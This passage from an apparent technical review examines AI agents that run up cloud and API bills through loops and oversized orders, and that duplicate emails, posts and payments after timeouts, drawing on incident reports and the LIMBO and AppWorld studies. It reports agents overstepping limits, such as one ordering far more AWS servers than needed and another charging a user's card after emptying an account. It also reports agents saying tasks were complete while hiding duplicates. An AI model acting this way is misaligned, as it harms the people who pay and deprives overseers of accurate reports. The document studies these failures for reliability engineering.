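Maintainers also can't recover the time they spend reading such messages, and agents can waste that time without being stuck in a loop. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote that the project Pi had automatically closed 2,504 issues and 714 pull requests from people it hadn't approved. Only 60 of those pull requests were later merged. Some came from agents whose owners didn't know they had submitted anything.

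A deployment can do the most lasting damage. If a commit starts a workflow that releases a new version to customers, reverting the commit doesn't withdraw that version. The team has to deploy again, and that doesn't correct any orders the faulty version mishandled. Some projects also deploy software when a particular comment appears. Mercer cites a warning in Claude Code's documentation that the agent's replies can trigger such comment-based automation.

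## Runaway API and cloud bills

Model providers charge for the tokens their models read and write, and cloud companies rent out computers by the hour, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill even if it only reads data.

The best accounts of these bills usually come from the people who paid them. They know what they asked the agent to do, but many were also seeking a refund, and few have published their full logs.

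### A review after every push

A workflow that runs after every push quickly becomes expensive if each run costs money. *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude* (gogo_tanaka, 2026) describes how a company spent that sum, about $10,000, in roughly a day on Claude Code Review, a paid Anthropic service that examines pull requests. The company had set the service to run after every push. A coding agent read the review comments, decided which ones deserved a fix and pushed its changes, and each push started another review.

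The reviews cost $25.81 each on average, so the bill would cover nearly 400 of them. The team had also stacked its pull requests, meaning each one built on the one before. A fix to the first had to go into all the others, and each update was another push. In a stack of ten, a fix to the first pull request triggers ten reviews, and a fix to the second triggers nine. Fixing each pull request once takes 55 reviews, or about $1,420.

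The loop could have ended if the reviewer had run out of criticisms or the agent had skipped the rest, but both depended on a model's judgment. Setting the service to review each pull request only once would have broken the loop. gogo_tanaka noticed the spending on a Saturday evening in a feed of card transactions. The coding agent ran on a flat-rate subscription, so using it gave little sign that costs were rising elsewhere. The company had a monthly limit of $10,000, but spending exceeded it, partly because the usage figures lagged. gogo_tanaka was requesting a refund when the article appeared.

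### Servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practice the routing technology behind the internet. On May 9, 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent explained that its user had set a deadline of the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. Lan Tian is a network engineer who did not pay the bill, and takes the payer's side of the story from chat logs.

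The agent ordered far more cloud capacity than it needed. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, it chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. By community estimates, a single server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

The agent had listed the equipment in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds whatever a template describes. It then applied the template repeatedly, creating more copies of the whole set. Applying an unchanged template to an existing set normally changes nothing, so the agent presumably asked for a new set each time. Keeping the same name for the set would have prevented the copies.

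So the bill had at least two causes, an oversized order and its repetition, and InfoQ doesn't break down how much each contributed. Some DN42 participants may also have run up the bill on purpose, judging by two section headings in Lan Tian's article. One is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", where egress is data leaving AWS, which usually costs extra. The other is "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent", where a tarpit is a website that keeps an automated visitor busy with endless pages.

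The operator shut the agent down after about a day and learned the cost from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". An access key restricted to starting a few small servers would have kept the cost down with any agent.

### A loop in the code that an agent wrote

Google AI Studio's Build feature is an agent that writes web applications on request. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that an application Build wrote around June 9, 2026 contained a faulty loop. The loop was supposed to call Gemini, Google's model, until a condition was met, but that never happened. The user ran the code unchanged, and it made paid calls until they managed to stop it.

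The user didn't give the number of calls or the amount billed, and said only that the calls happened over "a short amount of time". They said the cause was a lack of limits on retries after an error. In a second post, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code in Google AI Studio Build*, they added screen recordings and complained that the cost counter was also wrong. Google's cloud support had told them it couldn't handle the dispute and sent them to the forum. In their follow-up there, they were still asking for an update.

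According to the user, the loop was in the application the agent wrote, so a limit on the agent's turns wouldn't have stopped it. Such a limit also wouldn't have stopped the two background scripts that Ash started in *Agents of Chaos*. Generated code needs its own limit, such as five attempts per request.

### Forty-six checks overnight

Claude Code's /loop command repeats an instruction on a schedule. In the Reddit post *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, procrastinator_eng describes using it to check open pull requests every 30 minutes, forgetting about it and waking up to an email saying that their usage limit was gone. The loop had run 46 times in 26 hours. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* dates the incident to late April 2026 and adds that the developer had set no spending cap.

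The checks read data without changing it, so the bill was probably their only lasting effect. Claude Code deletes such loops after seven days, which still allows 336 checks at one every half hour.

procrastinator_eng doesn't mention a refund. The post does mention corporate security rules, so an employer may have paid. It blames most of the cost on the growing length of the conversation, which is a real effect but turns out to be too small to explain this bill.

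### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

A model has no memory between calls, so the harness normally sends it the whole conversation again on every turn. If each turn adds *c* tokens, the first turn sends *c* tokens, the second sends 2*c*, and turn *n* sends *nc*. The total input after *n* turns is:

*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Suppose an agent resends the whole conversation each turn, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, perhaps a tool call and its result. After 500 turns, the conversation contains one million tokens, but the agent has sent 250.5 million input tokens in total. After 250 turns, it had sent 62.75 million, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadrupled the input.

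Providers soften this with prompt caching. The provider keeps the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less to use it again. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million to write tokens to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read them back. The agent's input would then cost:

| | 250 turns | 500 turns |
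|---|---|---|
| No caching | $251 | $1,002 |
| The cache works on every turn | $15 | $55 |
| The cache expires before every turn | $314 | $1,253 |

When the cache works, each turn writes only its 2,000 new tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it. Over 500 turns, the writing costs $5 and the reading about $50. When the cache expires, the harness writes the whole history again at the higher write price, so caching costs more than not caching. The model's output would add at most $20, even if the model had written every token in the conversation.

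Caching lowers the price of resending the history, but the number of tokens read still grows with the square of the number of turns until the conversation fills the model's context. On turn 500, the agent sends one million tokens, the most Opus 5.5 can take, and the harness then has to shorten the conversation. A loop that stays near this limit keeps costing up to $4 per turn without caching, or about 20 cents with it.

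A five-minute cache saves little for a loop that mostly waits. procrastinator_eng's loop ran every 30 minutes, so the cache had always expired. By the twentieth hour, the conversation had grown to about 800,000 tokens. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) lists the rates for Opus models since version 4.5, including the one used here: $6.25 per million tokens for a five-minute cache write and $0.50 for a read. At that length, each check cost about $5 to write the history to the cache again, while reading it from a live cache would have cost 40 cents. Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day*, a software vendor's blog post, describes the same problem in another loop that repeatedly checked the status of its work.

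But even 46 writes of 800,000 tokens each would cost only $230, and that overestimates the cost because the conversation was shorter for most of the night. If each check took ten more model calls, reading the history from the cache would add about $184. That leaves more than $5,500 unexplained.

The rest probably came from other sessions. procrastinator_eng had also left a long analytics session open. After readers criticized the post, procrastinator_eng added that loops had been running in parallel in several sessions on different machines. The "one command" in the title referred to /loop in general. AI Productivity missed this when it estimated that a cap of ten runs would have kept the cost under $1,500, because it spread the whole bill over the 46 runs of a single loop.

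### Large bills without a loop

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that offers models from several companies, including Anthropic. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells tools for managing cloud costs, describes a customer who ran "a few experiments" with Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. The invoice 30 days later included $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges. The experiments had also used up $8,026.54 in credits.

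This description gives no evidence that an agent looped or repeated any action. A few experiments with an expensive model and long inputs could produce the same bill, so the case is better evidence about alerts than about runaway repetition. It isn't clear whether AWS refunded any of the bill.

The customer had set an alert for any AWS service whose cost jumped by at least $100 and 40 percent, and Bedrock's cost met both thresholds. But AWS warned in its documentation that the alerting tool didn't monitor Claude on Bedrock, because Claude counted as a third-party product. AWS (2026) extended the tool to such models automatically on August 19.

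In another Bedrock case, reported by InfoQ, attackers took access keys from one of a three-person agency's servers and used them to call Claude. AWS charged the agency $14,000 for a single day, when it normally paid $10 to $15 a month. The agency's own chatbot was meant to use a cheap model and cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model on Bedrock. A limit on the chatbot's turns would not have helped because the attackers weren't using the chatbot. Restricting the keys to the one cheap model would have reduced the damage.

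According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, an Amazon project to match author records with product listings went 860 percent over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. The Next Web blames the choice of an expensive model by default and a lack of safeguards. The model's price can explain only part of the overrun. The budget implied by these figures is about $190,000, and the same job would still have cost $600,000 with the cheaper model that The Next Web suggests, which is a third of the price. Amazon may have processed more records than planned or sent more text with each one. A retry loop is also possible, but The Next Web mentions retry loops only as a general cause of high bills.

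### Why billing alerts arrive late

When an agent starts a server on AWS, the request appears in an activity log within minutes. The cost can take up to 24 hours to reach the billing data, as InfoQ explained in July 2026, because a provider first has to collect the usage records, price them and apply any discounts or credits.

AWS's budget tool uses this delayed data, and AWS's documentation gives the same 24-hour figure for anomaly alerts. The DN42 agent ran up its bill in about a day, so a budget alert might have arrived after the operator had shut the agent down. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the tool would have compared it with old figures.

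Model providers' dashboards can be even slower to show spending. When procrastinator_eng checked Anthropic's usage page, it showed only a fraction of the night's charges. According to the post, the lag is several days. People who wait for the invoice find out about overspending last, as in a story freeCodeCamp retells about four agents that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

InfoQ's main recommendation is to set alerts on actions instead of costs. An alert for each new CloudFormation set could have reached the DN42 operator within minutes of the first set's creation, before most of the copies existed. It would also have flagged the oversized order, which a detector that checks only for repetition would have missed.

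### Alerts and caps

Even a prompt budget alert can't limit spending until someone reads it. Jesse Davies, a developer who monitored his accounts closely, had set an alert at 10 Australian dollars on Google's cloud. Index.vn reports that one morning in April 2026 he found a bill of 25,672.86 Australian dollars, after about 60,000 unauthorized requests overnight. An agent's loop didn't cause these charges either, but the alert would not have stopped one. A spending cap blocks further calls without anyone having to respond.

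Some caps are only a little better than alerts because they rely on the same late data. Google introduced monthly spending caps for Gemini on March 16, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the caps take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime.

The delay can be much longer. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user describes testing one of Google's research agents on a document of about 65,000 tokens with a spending cap of €8. When the agent reported an error, the user assumed it had stopped. Four days later, Google emailed to say it had paused the service because of the cap. By then the user owed €138. The billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens, enough to send the document 400 times. The user concluded the agent had kept looping for 92 hours after reporting failure. Google waived most of the debt but insisted on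 about €18, on top of the €8 the user had already paid in.

A harness can enforce a stricter cap without waiting for the bill. Each response from Anthropic's API includes the number of tokens used, so the harness can multiply that number by the list price and keep a running total. If the limit were $20 and $19.50 had already been spent, the harness would refuse a call that could cost 80 cents.

procrastinator_eng recommends something weaker, which is to add a stopping condition to the instruction, such as three hours or the merging of all the pull requests. Claude then has to end the loop itself. The post also warns that a setting called max_turns limits the steps within one check but not the number of checks. *How to Cap a Claude Code Loop's Spend* adds that Claude Code has a built-in hard limit for loops run from a script, but no setting that stops an interactive loop at a given sum.

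A running total has to cover all sessions. If ten sessions each have their own $20 limit, together they can spend $200, and procrastinator_eng was running several loops in parallel. Each session also has to update the total before it sends a call. Otherwise two sessions can read the same remaining balance and both spend it, much as two of Bob's sessions posted the same comment.

Each service that charges money needs its own cap. A limit on model use wouldn't have stopped the charges for the DN42 agent's servers, since AWS billed for those separately. InfoQ suggests giving the agent a separate AWS account with a rule that denies large servers. The rule works immediately because it doesn't depend on cost figures. But the agent could still start hundreds of small servers, so it would also need a limit on their number.

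### When someone else bears the cost

In the DN42, AI Studio and /loop cases, the bill went to the operator or perhaps the operator's employer. The operator therefore had a reason to stop the agent and could ask a company for a refund. Companies respond differently to such requests. AWS reduced a bill, and Google waived part of one. Fortune (2026) reported that a chief executive named Jenkins, after spending $1,000 in a weekend, complained that Claude has "no refund button".

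People whose services an agent overloads have no such bill to dispute. Most DN42 participants run their part of the network on small rented servers, which a scan at 20 gigabits per second could easily have overwhelmed. InfoQ doesn't report that the scan reached that speed, but the participants still had to deal with the agent. They eventually banned it and made a rule that only real people could take part. AWS's discount to the operator didn't compensate the participants for their time.

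Repeated requests can even add charges to a stranger's bill. Willison (2024) described a case from before agents were common. AWS charged a customer named Maciej for other people's attempts to upload files to his AWS storage, although it had rejected every attempt. It refunded him as an exception, and Jeff Barr of AWS agreed that customers shouldn't have to pay for unauthorized requests they didn't initiate.

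An agent that kept retrying a rejected upload could run up the bill of anyone whose provider charges for failed requests. Its operator would see only error messages, and a cap on the operator's own spending wouldn't trigger, because someone else would be paying. The harness can prevent this by not retrying requests that were refused for lack of permission, since the same request with the same credentials will almost certainly fail again.

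## Duplicate actions after a timeout: the LIMBO experiment

When a service refuses a request for lack of permission, the refusal shows the agent that nothing happened, but a timeout doesn't show whether the service carried out the request.

Real incidents are poor evidence of what agents do after a timeout, because the people involved rarely have a complete record of what each service executed. In the LIMBO experiment, Li simulated the services, broke them in controlled ways and recorded everything they did across 25,930 test runs. The strongest models handled the textbook case almost perfectly but duplicated actions more than half the time when the original request was merely slow.

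### How the experiment works

Besides billing, mail and deployment, LIMBO simulates social media, support tickets and a database. Li wrote twelve kinds of office task that use these services. In one, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then emails the finance team. Every task ends with a request to do each thing exactly once.

In most runs, a fault affects one chosen write. Some of the twelve fault modes are easy to interpret, such as a busy service returning an instruction to try again later. Others produce the same timeout or server error whether or not the write took effect.

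Li tested nine models from five companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models mostly ran in a simple loop that Li wrote, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Every model faced the same faults at the same points in the same tasks.

The services record each effect in a ledger hidden from the agent, and a program uses the ledger to grade the run. A run is an exactly-once success if it has no duplicate effects and no missing required effects.

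Agents' only alternative to guessing was to ask a simulated on-call operator, who looked up what had happened to any write that returned an error and replied after 15 simulated minutes.

### One email, sent twice

Most of the duplicates in LIMBO came from two faults that an agent can't resolve by checking right away, while agents handled a third fault well.

In a lost acknowledgement, the service executes the write, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent can confirm that the write succeeded by checking the service's records. In a late commit, the service executes the write only after the agent has seen the timeout, so an early check finds nothing. In a redelivery, the network delivers the same request twice and the service executes both copies. The agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check.

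Suppose an agent emails an invoice and the request times out after 10 seconds. The mail service sends the email at 90 seconds, and the email takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder.

| Time since the first request | Without a key | With the same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
| 90 seconds | The service sends the email | The service sends the email |
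| 130 seconds | The agent searches the Sent folder, finds nothing and sends again; a second email goes out | The agent searches, finds nothing and sends again; the service recognizes the key and returns the first result |
| 210 seconds | The first email appears in the Sent folder | The email appears in the Sent folder |
| Emails received | 2 | 1 |

The agent without a key knew about the 120-second lag and waited for it to pass, but it counted from the timeout instead of from when the email went out, a time it didn't know. Real models consistently made the same mistake. In Li's late-commit runs, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write produced a duplicate, and nearly all of them were relying on records that lagged.

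The key would have prevented a duplicate even if the agent had sent the email again at 30 seconds. That copy would have gone out, and the service would have discarded the original when it got to it at 90 seconds.

### Why checking can't always prevent a duplicate

An agent can fairly easily perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that guaranteeing both, so that the action happens exactly once, is harder. Li proves two propositions about when an agent can do this.

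The first proposition compares two worlds in which a write times out. The write isn't idempotent and accepts no key. In the first world, the service never executes it. In the second, the service executes it after a delay *δ*. The service's records lag by *λ*. Suppose a policy acts only on what the agent observes and always completes the task in the first world within a time *T* after the timeout. By the proposition, this policy produces a duplicate in the second world whenever *δ* > *T* + *λ*.

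The proof is short:

1. In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it does this by time *T*.
2. In the second world, the original has no visible effect until *δ* + *λ*. Up to that point, every check gives the same result as in the first world.
3. The agent therefore sends the request again in the second world too, and the original also takes effect.

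The stated condition is stricter than necessary. The argument holds if the agent repeats the request before the original becomes visible. In the email example, the agent repeated it 80 seconds too early.

A smarter model can't solve this problem by reasoning better, because it can't observe anything that distinguishes the two cases. But the proposition applies only to a policy that always finishes the job. An agent can avoid duplicates by stopping and reporting that it doesn't know whether the invoice was sent, though the customer may then never get it.

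A known limit on how late a request can be processed also solves the problem, but few services publish one. If the mail service guaranteed to send or drop every request within 90 seconds, the agent could search at 210 seconds and trust the result.

The second proposition is that reusing one key is enough to ensure a request is executed exactly once. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent must also keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The result then holds whether the network lost, delayed, or duplicated the original request, the service stopped partway through it, or the reply was lost. All copies share a key, so at most one takes effect, and the acknowledgement shows that at least one did.

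In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) turn these results into a rule for judging a single retry. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result meets neither condition. A retry that breaks the rule doesn't always create a duplicate, so counting only duplicates would give some agents credit for luck.

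### How often agents duplicated

In Li's pooled results, six frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs after a lost acknowledgement, 56% after a late commit and 74% after a redelivery. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs even after a lost acknowledgement.

The low figure shows that strong models have learned that a timeout doesn't mean failure, and they almost always checked before trying again. They did worse when the service executed the write and then returned a server error, with duplicates in 8% of runs. This may be because an error looks more like a definite failure than silence does. The weaker models reached 47% after these errors. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini got such an error after sending an email and simply sent it again.

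GPT-6 Astra duplicated the write in 25% of the late-commit runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 68% and Grok 4.7 in 72%. Two runs of a task to announce a software release on LinkedIn show one possible reason for the difference. In both, the request timed out before the post went through. Claude Opus listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again and finished. The original then appeared as well. GPT-6 Astra also looked for the post but then asked the operator, and only one announcement went out.

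In Li's statistical analysis, the choice of model accounts for only 8% of the explained variation in duplicates for faults that a check can't resolve. This figure understates how much the model matters for late commits, because the analysis combines them with redeliveries. No model can do much after a redelivery, and eight of the nine had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%.

That near-identical rate probably reflects Li's choice of writes more than any property of the models. Charges and Mastodon posts accepted idempotency keys, and agents nearly always sent one. Some other writes were idempotent. The rest had no protection against a second delivery, whatever the agent did.

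Most of the duplicates were therefore emails, posts, tickets, comments, database rows and deployments, and few were charges. When a write accepted a key and a fault hid its effect, the frontier models duplicated the write in only 1.5% of runs, but that result depends on the key. In a case study in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned a server error. In one attempt, the agent checked its payments before continuing, but in another it started again from the first coworker without checking. The extra $200 emptied the account balance, so the agent paid the last coworker from the user's card.

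### What changes when every write accepts a key

To measure the effect of keys directly, Li reran part of the experiment with four models, three of them frontier models, and let every write that wasn't already idempotent accept a key. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The improvement was largest for the faults that checking can't resolve:

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys on every write |
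|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the write took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch cut off halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of runs, although their only prompt to do so was a sentence in each tool's description. The remaining duplicates came from keys that were missing or changed. Agents repeated a late write with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

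This suggests an easy improvement, in which the harness chooses one key for each intended action and substitutes it for whatever key the model supplies on a retry. This would also help with models that handle keys less reliably than those in LIMBO. Liu and colleagues found that one such model often used a wrong key labeled as a "recovery key".

Li also tested whether agents could wait longer. When every late request landed after exactly 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes plus the known lag before checking reached 99% exactly-once success. The average run took 3.8 simulated minutes, compared with 2.9 without the rule. Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. But when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour gave only 84% success and lengthened the average run to about 50 minutes. Keys, which the harness attached if the model omitted them,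 gave 94% success in a minute and a half.

### How services honor keys

In LIMBO's original design, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one. Li thinks many real services may accept keys for an even smaller share of such writes. Services that do offer keys often do so mainly for requests involving money. Shopify's *Idempotent requests*, for example, lists card payments, subscription billing and records of revenue among the requests that accept keys. This is understandable, because a double charge leads to a complaint and a refund, but it leaves an agent's other writes less protected.

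Stripe, a payment company whose rules Li used as a model for billing, accepts keys on every request that creates or updates something through the older version of its interface. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the first result of such a request and returns it for any repeat with the same key, but rejects a repeat with different details, such as a new amount.

The second rule matters for agents because a model may word the same message slightly differently each time. If a mail service followed Stripe's rules, an agent that retried with the same key but a rephrased email would get an error. That is much better than sending a second email, as long as the agent doesn't respond by retrying with a new key.

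Stripe's older interface also departs from the second proposition in one way. If the first attempt fails with a server error after execution has begun, Stripe saves that error and returns it for every repeat. An agent that follows the advice to retry until it gets an acknowledgement could then retry until the key expires. It might change the key to get past the error, which is safe only if the first attempt had no effect. In its newer interface, Stripe tries to complete the failed work when a repeat arrives and returns an updated result.

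Keys also expire. Stripe may remove them after 24 hours, and Lead Bank keeps them for 48. If a charge times out on Friday and the agent retries it with the same key on Monday, Stripe may treat it as a new charge. By then the Friday charge should be visible in the customer's records, so checking them works well once the key has expired. An agent that resumes old work should check the records and also reuse the original key.

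A database can sometimes provide the same protection without a key. In *UndoBench* (2026), a simple retry after a lost acknowledgement caused a duplicate in all 400 runs of five tasks that had neither keys nor database rules to prevent it. In another task, a database rule against two entries with the same identifier blocked every retry.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's harness after a write had taken effect but before the harness recorded it. With keys in place and no check of the service's records after the restart, none of 100 such crashes led to a duplicate, but the harness couldn't determine in any of them whether the write had happened. Xu's harness reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend it. By Li's second proposition, resending it with the same key would have resolved the ambiguity, as long as the service returned the earlier result.

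### Retries that the model never sees

Li found that automatic retries in the software beneath the model cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicate action before the model could check anything.

A developer could easily miss this, because automatic retries look like an improvement by the usual measures of speed, cost and task success. The agents still completed nearly all their tasks, since a task counts as completed even if a customer gets two emails. They also used about 30% fewer tokens and took less than half as long, because they spent less time investigating errors.

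Developers can avoid the damage without turning off all retries. Li also tried a layer that retried only when a service returned a "too busy" or "temporarily unavailable" response, and exactly-once success was about the same as without retries. In LIMBO those responses always mean the write hasn't happened. A harness can also safely repeat a write that carries a key. AWS advises developers of long-running programs to generate the key once and pass it to every attempt, because a program that makes a fresh key each time it restarts loses the protection.

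Otherwise, the choice of harness made little difference. The same models duplicated writes in 26% of runs in Li's simple loop and in 27% to 30% in the three production harnesses. Li gave all the harnesses the same introductory instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible, so their results could differ more in normal use.

### Two safeguards that made things worse

In Li's results, frontier models caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check their work, the opposite of what one would expect. When a fault hid the effect of a write, they duplicated it in 13% of runs if the service had no list of past actions, in 31% if the list lagged, and in 28% if it was up to date.

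This happened because agents without a list asked the operator in 87% of runs, while agents with one usually checked it themselves and trusted the result. An up-to-date list didn't prevent this, because it couldn't show a request that the service hadn't executed yet. The lag caused additional harm when an acknowledgement was lost. In those cases, agents that checked before repeating the write caused duplicates 13.4% of the time with lagging lists and 0.8% with current ones.

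This result depends on asking a well-informed person as much as on the lists. LIMBO's operator always tells the truth and replies after 15 minutes, long after the 90 seconds a late request usually takes to land. A real colleague might look at the same outdated list and give the wrong answer. The comparison is also narrow, because the only writes without a list were posts to a single social network. Tool descriptions should state how late a request can land as well as how far the records lag, but the result doesn't justify removing such lists.

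The other surprise came from a safety layer that Li calls a guard. It attaches keys where services accept them, checks the records before allowing an identical write, and blocks any repeat it can't verify. It also adds a note to the error message telling the model that the outcome is unknown and that the guard will check before any identical retry.

The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for the weakest of the four models tested with it. But it also raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate after late commits from 50% to 71%. In those runs, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator 12% of the time without the guard and 3% with it. It retried more often with the guard, apparently relying on the guard's check, which also couldn't detect a late request. Li recommends that a harness attach keys silently, or state that an outcome is uncertain without saying it will resolve it.

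### Reports of completion

In Li's main comparison, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the final report had a field for this. A manager reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second email.

Not all of these reports were careless. After a redelivery, the agent could not have known about the second copy. Claude Opus had more reason to mention uncertainty about the LinkedIn post, because it had received a timeout. It listed the posts again after republishing, but the original had not yet appeared, so the list showed no duplicate.

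*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes Rubicon, a smaller test of 30 live runs in which reports of completion also hid duplicates. Rubicon's results show that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, accepts a duplicated refund. A company that compared agents by such scores wouldn't notice the duplication.

The agents also showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

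### What the percentages measure

LIMBO's duplicate rates apply only after a fault occurs. If one email in 10,000 had a late commit, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate for every 18,000 emails. Nobody can calculate the real-world duplicate rate from this experiment, because Li injected the faults and chose which writes they hit. The services are also simulated, though Li modeled them on documented practice.

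The instructions were unusually favorable to the agents because they ended by asking for everything to happen exactly once, which few people do. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late commits, but hardly changed for redeliveries. On the resolvable faults, the rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. In another test, removing the information about lagging records from the tool descriptions raised duplicates from 22% to 34%. Ordinary users with ordinary tools will probably get somewhat worse results than the headline figures.

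When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single decision to make after a timeout, it left the matter unresolved in all 128 trials. In LIMBO, the same model could make up to 40 tool calls and duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but an agent that at first declines to retry may still retry a few steps later.

LIMBO is a preprint by one author, Li, who fixed the main comparison in advance. Li later added the tests of keys on every write, of longer waits and of the missing instruction, and labels them exploratory. This is a minor worry because keys made such a large difference, for reasons that are well understood. A greater limitation is that each run contains a single fault and ends after a few dozen steps, so LIMBO measures one or two extra executions and provides almost no evidence about runaway repetition such as Chris Boyd's 500 messages.

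### A wrapper that checks before retrying

A month before LIMBO, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reported much better results from checking. Its wrapper, a layer between the model and its tools, checks the state of the service after an unclear failure. It reports success if the action has taken effect and otherwise tries once more with the same key.

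The LIMBO experiment tested the wrapper in a simulation with one model, a small version of Google's Gemini, and two tasks. In one, the agent activates a customer's account and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. Each task ran 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the highest level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

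These gains are partly due to the choice of comparison. The agent without the wrapper was told to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. That is a fair imitation of a harness with blind automatic retries, but not of a strong model using its own judgment. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction in duplicates was significant in every setting, but in two of the six, the p-values they report are just above the usual threshold.

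A further test on the first task suggests that most of the wrapper's benefit came from the check. A version that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries. It also completed more tasks than the full wrapper, 80% against 72%. In all three versions, the completion and duplicate rates add up to 100%, so hardly any run seems to have failed because an action was missing. Retries therefore had little to fix. If more requests had failed to arrive, never retrying would have left customers without their welcome message.

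Li reproduced the check-first part of the wrapper, without the keys, and found much smaller effects. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and stayed the same or fell by a point for the other three. Those three usually checked on their own, and most of their remaining duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries. A hypothetical wrapper that could detect every request still in transit reached only 87%, because it couldn't stop the network from delivering a write twice. With the guard and keys on every write, success reached 99%.

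## Duplicate orders after a program fails halfway: the AppWorld study

The agents in LIMBO duplicated nothing when Li injected no fault. Agents that write programs may duplicate actions even without an injected fault, because their own code can fail after changing something.

Many agents act by writing short programs instead of making one tool call at a time. The harness runs each program from the top until it finishes or an error stops it, and any write before the error stays in effect. After an error, the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov studied this behavior in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* and call it a recovery after partial execution.

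### A bug on the third line

Suppose a user asks an agent to order two mugs. The agent writes a program that adds the mugs to the cart, saves the delivery address and places the order. The third line fails because the agent misspelled a field name. The agent corrects the spelling and reruns the whole program.

| Line | After the first run | After the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Add two mugs to the cart | Two mugs in the cart | Four mugs in the cart |
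| Save the delivery address | One saved address | Two identical addresses |
| Place the order | Error, no order | An order for four mugs |

The agent mistook the failure of one line for the failure of the whole program. The network worked throughout, every reply arrived, and the error message was accurate, since the order had failed.

If the order had gone through and the program had then failed while printing the confirmation number, running it again would have placed a second order.

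The agent can prevent both mistakes by reading back the cart, because the two mugs are already in it. In LIMBO, by contrast, a late request was invisible when the agent checked. The agent here could also rerun only the part of the program that failed.

### Thirty harmful recoveries

AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, including shopping, mail and payments, in which agents write Python code to carry out a user's tasks. Trofimov and Novikov searched 13,988 recorded AppWorld runs and found 1,897 programs that failed after at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent's new code repeated those writes.

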